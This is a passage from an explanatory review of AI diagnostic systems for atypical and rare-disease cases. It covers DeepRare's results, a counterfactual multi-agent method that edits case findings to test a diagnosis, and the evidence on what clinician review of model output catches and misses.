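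The best-known system of this type is DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues report that on that second set, it ranked the correct disease first in 39.5% of cases without its database of 67,795 solved cases, and in 51.6% to 56.0% with it. Similar past cases therefore seem to help a great deal, but they couldn't help with a disease that has no solved cases.

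*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that DeepRare's score of 95.4% is the average that ten specialists gave to the accuracy of the system's references in 180 cases. It is not the share of patients DeepRare diagnosed correctly.

### Changing findings to test a diagnosis

For atypical presentations, a system needs to check whether it is giving one finding too much weight. You, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, which came out in March. One model lists three possible diagnoses. Copies of it then play the roles of medical specialists, and each specialist selects findings that support a diagnosis and edits the case in one of six ways:

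- negating a finding, so that "fever" becomes "no fever"
- removing it
- replacing it with a different but plausible one
- making it milder
- making it more severe
- adding a new finding

The system diagnoses the edited case and calculates the counterfactual probability gap:

gap = |P(original diagnosis, original case) − P(new diagnosis, edited case)|

Suppose the model diagnoses pneumonia with a probability of 90%, and when the fever is removed from the case, it still diagnoses pneumonia but with a probability of 50%. The gap is 40 points, so the specialists treat the fever as important evidence. But if the model switched from pneumonia at 90% to pulmonary embolism at 90%, the gap would be zero even though removing the fever changed the diagnosis. The system partly corrects for this by also measuring how different the two diagnoses are in meaning.

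The specialists then discuss the case and the most informative edits. If at least 75% of them agree on a diagnosis, the system adopts it. If they don't reach that threshold within a set number of rounds, another copy of the model picks one of the three initial candidates.

The team tested seven models on three sets of 80 to 100 cases. With the new method, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy was 39.0%, 13.2 points higher than with a prompt that simply asked it to reason step by step. The gain for m1, a small medical model, was only 2.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 reached 55.2% with the method, about 4 points more than with a few worked examples in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate without the method than Llama 3.1 8B was with it, so using a stronger model raised accuracy more than the method did.

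You et al. tested Llama 3.1 8B on 30 cases, removing one part of the method at a time to find out which mattered most. Without the edits, accuracy fell from 43.3% (13 cases) to 23.3% (7 cases). The edits may well help, but with so few cases the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The limit of three candidates is a serious weakness for atypical patients. If a heart attack without chest pain isn't among the first three diagnoses, the discussion can't add it. In the study by Shikino and colleagues, GPT-4's top five contained the correct diagnosis in only 2 of the 10 least typical cases. A system restricted to three diagnoses from those lists would have missed the correct one in at least eight of the ten cases. Letting specialists propose new candidates would remove the limit. The system could also always include dangerous diseases that could fit the symptoms, but this would cause more false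 alarms.

The gap also measures how much the model relies on a finding, which may differ from how much it should. Suppose a model wrongly treats the absence of chest pain as strong evidence against a heart attack. Adding chest pain to the case would greatly change its diagnosis, and the specialists would conclude that chest pain is essential, which would reinforce the mistake. You et al. acknowledge that their method can't guarantee correct reasoning without outside medical knowledge. A reliable figure for how many heart attacks occur without chest pain would help here.

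The study doesn't establish whether the method works for atypical presentations, because the team grouped the results by disease and specialty rather than by typicality. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method beat the next best method by only 1.7 points on appendicitis, which was already easy, but by more on difficult case reports in cardiology, neurology and oncology. Those cases may be difficult because the disease is rare, the patient is atypical or the report is complicated.

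### What clinician review can catch

Most developers expect a doctor to check the output, and doctors benefit from these systems. Zheng and colleagues gave 150 cases to three physicians, who diagnosed 45.6% correctly on their own, 60.9% with help from DeepSeek-R1 and 69.1% with help from Deep-DxSearch. Even with Deep-DxSearch, they misdiagnosed nearly a third of the cases. To measure what review misses, researchers would have to count how often doctors accepted a wrong suggestion and how often they abandoned their own correct diagnosis.

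Clinicians can find many factual errors by reading a model's explanations closely. Two physicians on You and colleagues' team reviewed 12 pairs of explanations, comparing the new method with ordinary step-by-step prompting. They preferred the new method in two-thirds of comparisons but found factual errors in 37.5% of its explanations, so even the preferred kind of explanation needed checking.

A wrong answer is harder to reject when it is plausible. Schumacher and colleagues had medical students check whether simulated conversations fitted the intended diseases, and included 73 conversations paired with a wrong disease that was meant to be hard to reject. The students accepted about 26% of these pairs. Experienced doctors might do better, but they would also have less time for each case.

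Checking each reasoning step separately may not be enough either, because a series of reasonable steps can still end in a poor diagnosis. In a sample of 110 cases, physicians rated 99.3% of Deep-DxSearch's reasoning steps as valid or helpful. When they judged each case as a whole, they found only 66.7% of cases free of invented information and gave 59.1% the top rating for correctness. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the ratings used different scales and the system also took other kinds of steps.

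References help a doctor check a claim, but they don't show whether the system missed a better diagnosis. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* tested a retrieval system on 10,895 cases. Adding similar cases as support gave nearly every explanation citations but lowered the system's mean reciprocal rank from 0.391 to 0.355. A much simpler program that classified cases by their words scored 0.420, so a doctor who chose by citations would have picked the least accurate of the three.

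Review also depends on what the doctor can see. A doctor who has the original note can notice that "PE" might mean something else, but the rewritten note contains only "pulmonary edema". Similarly, a doctor given a list of five diseases won't consider a missing one unless they think of it independently. Doctors could guard against this by writing their own list before reading the model's, although that would take up some of the time the system is supposed to save.
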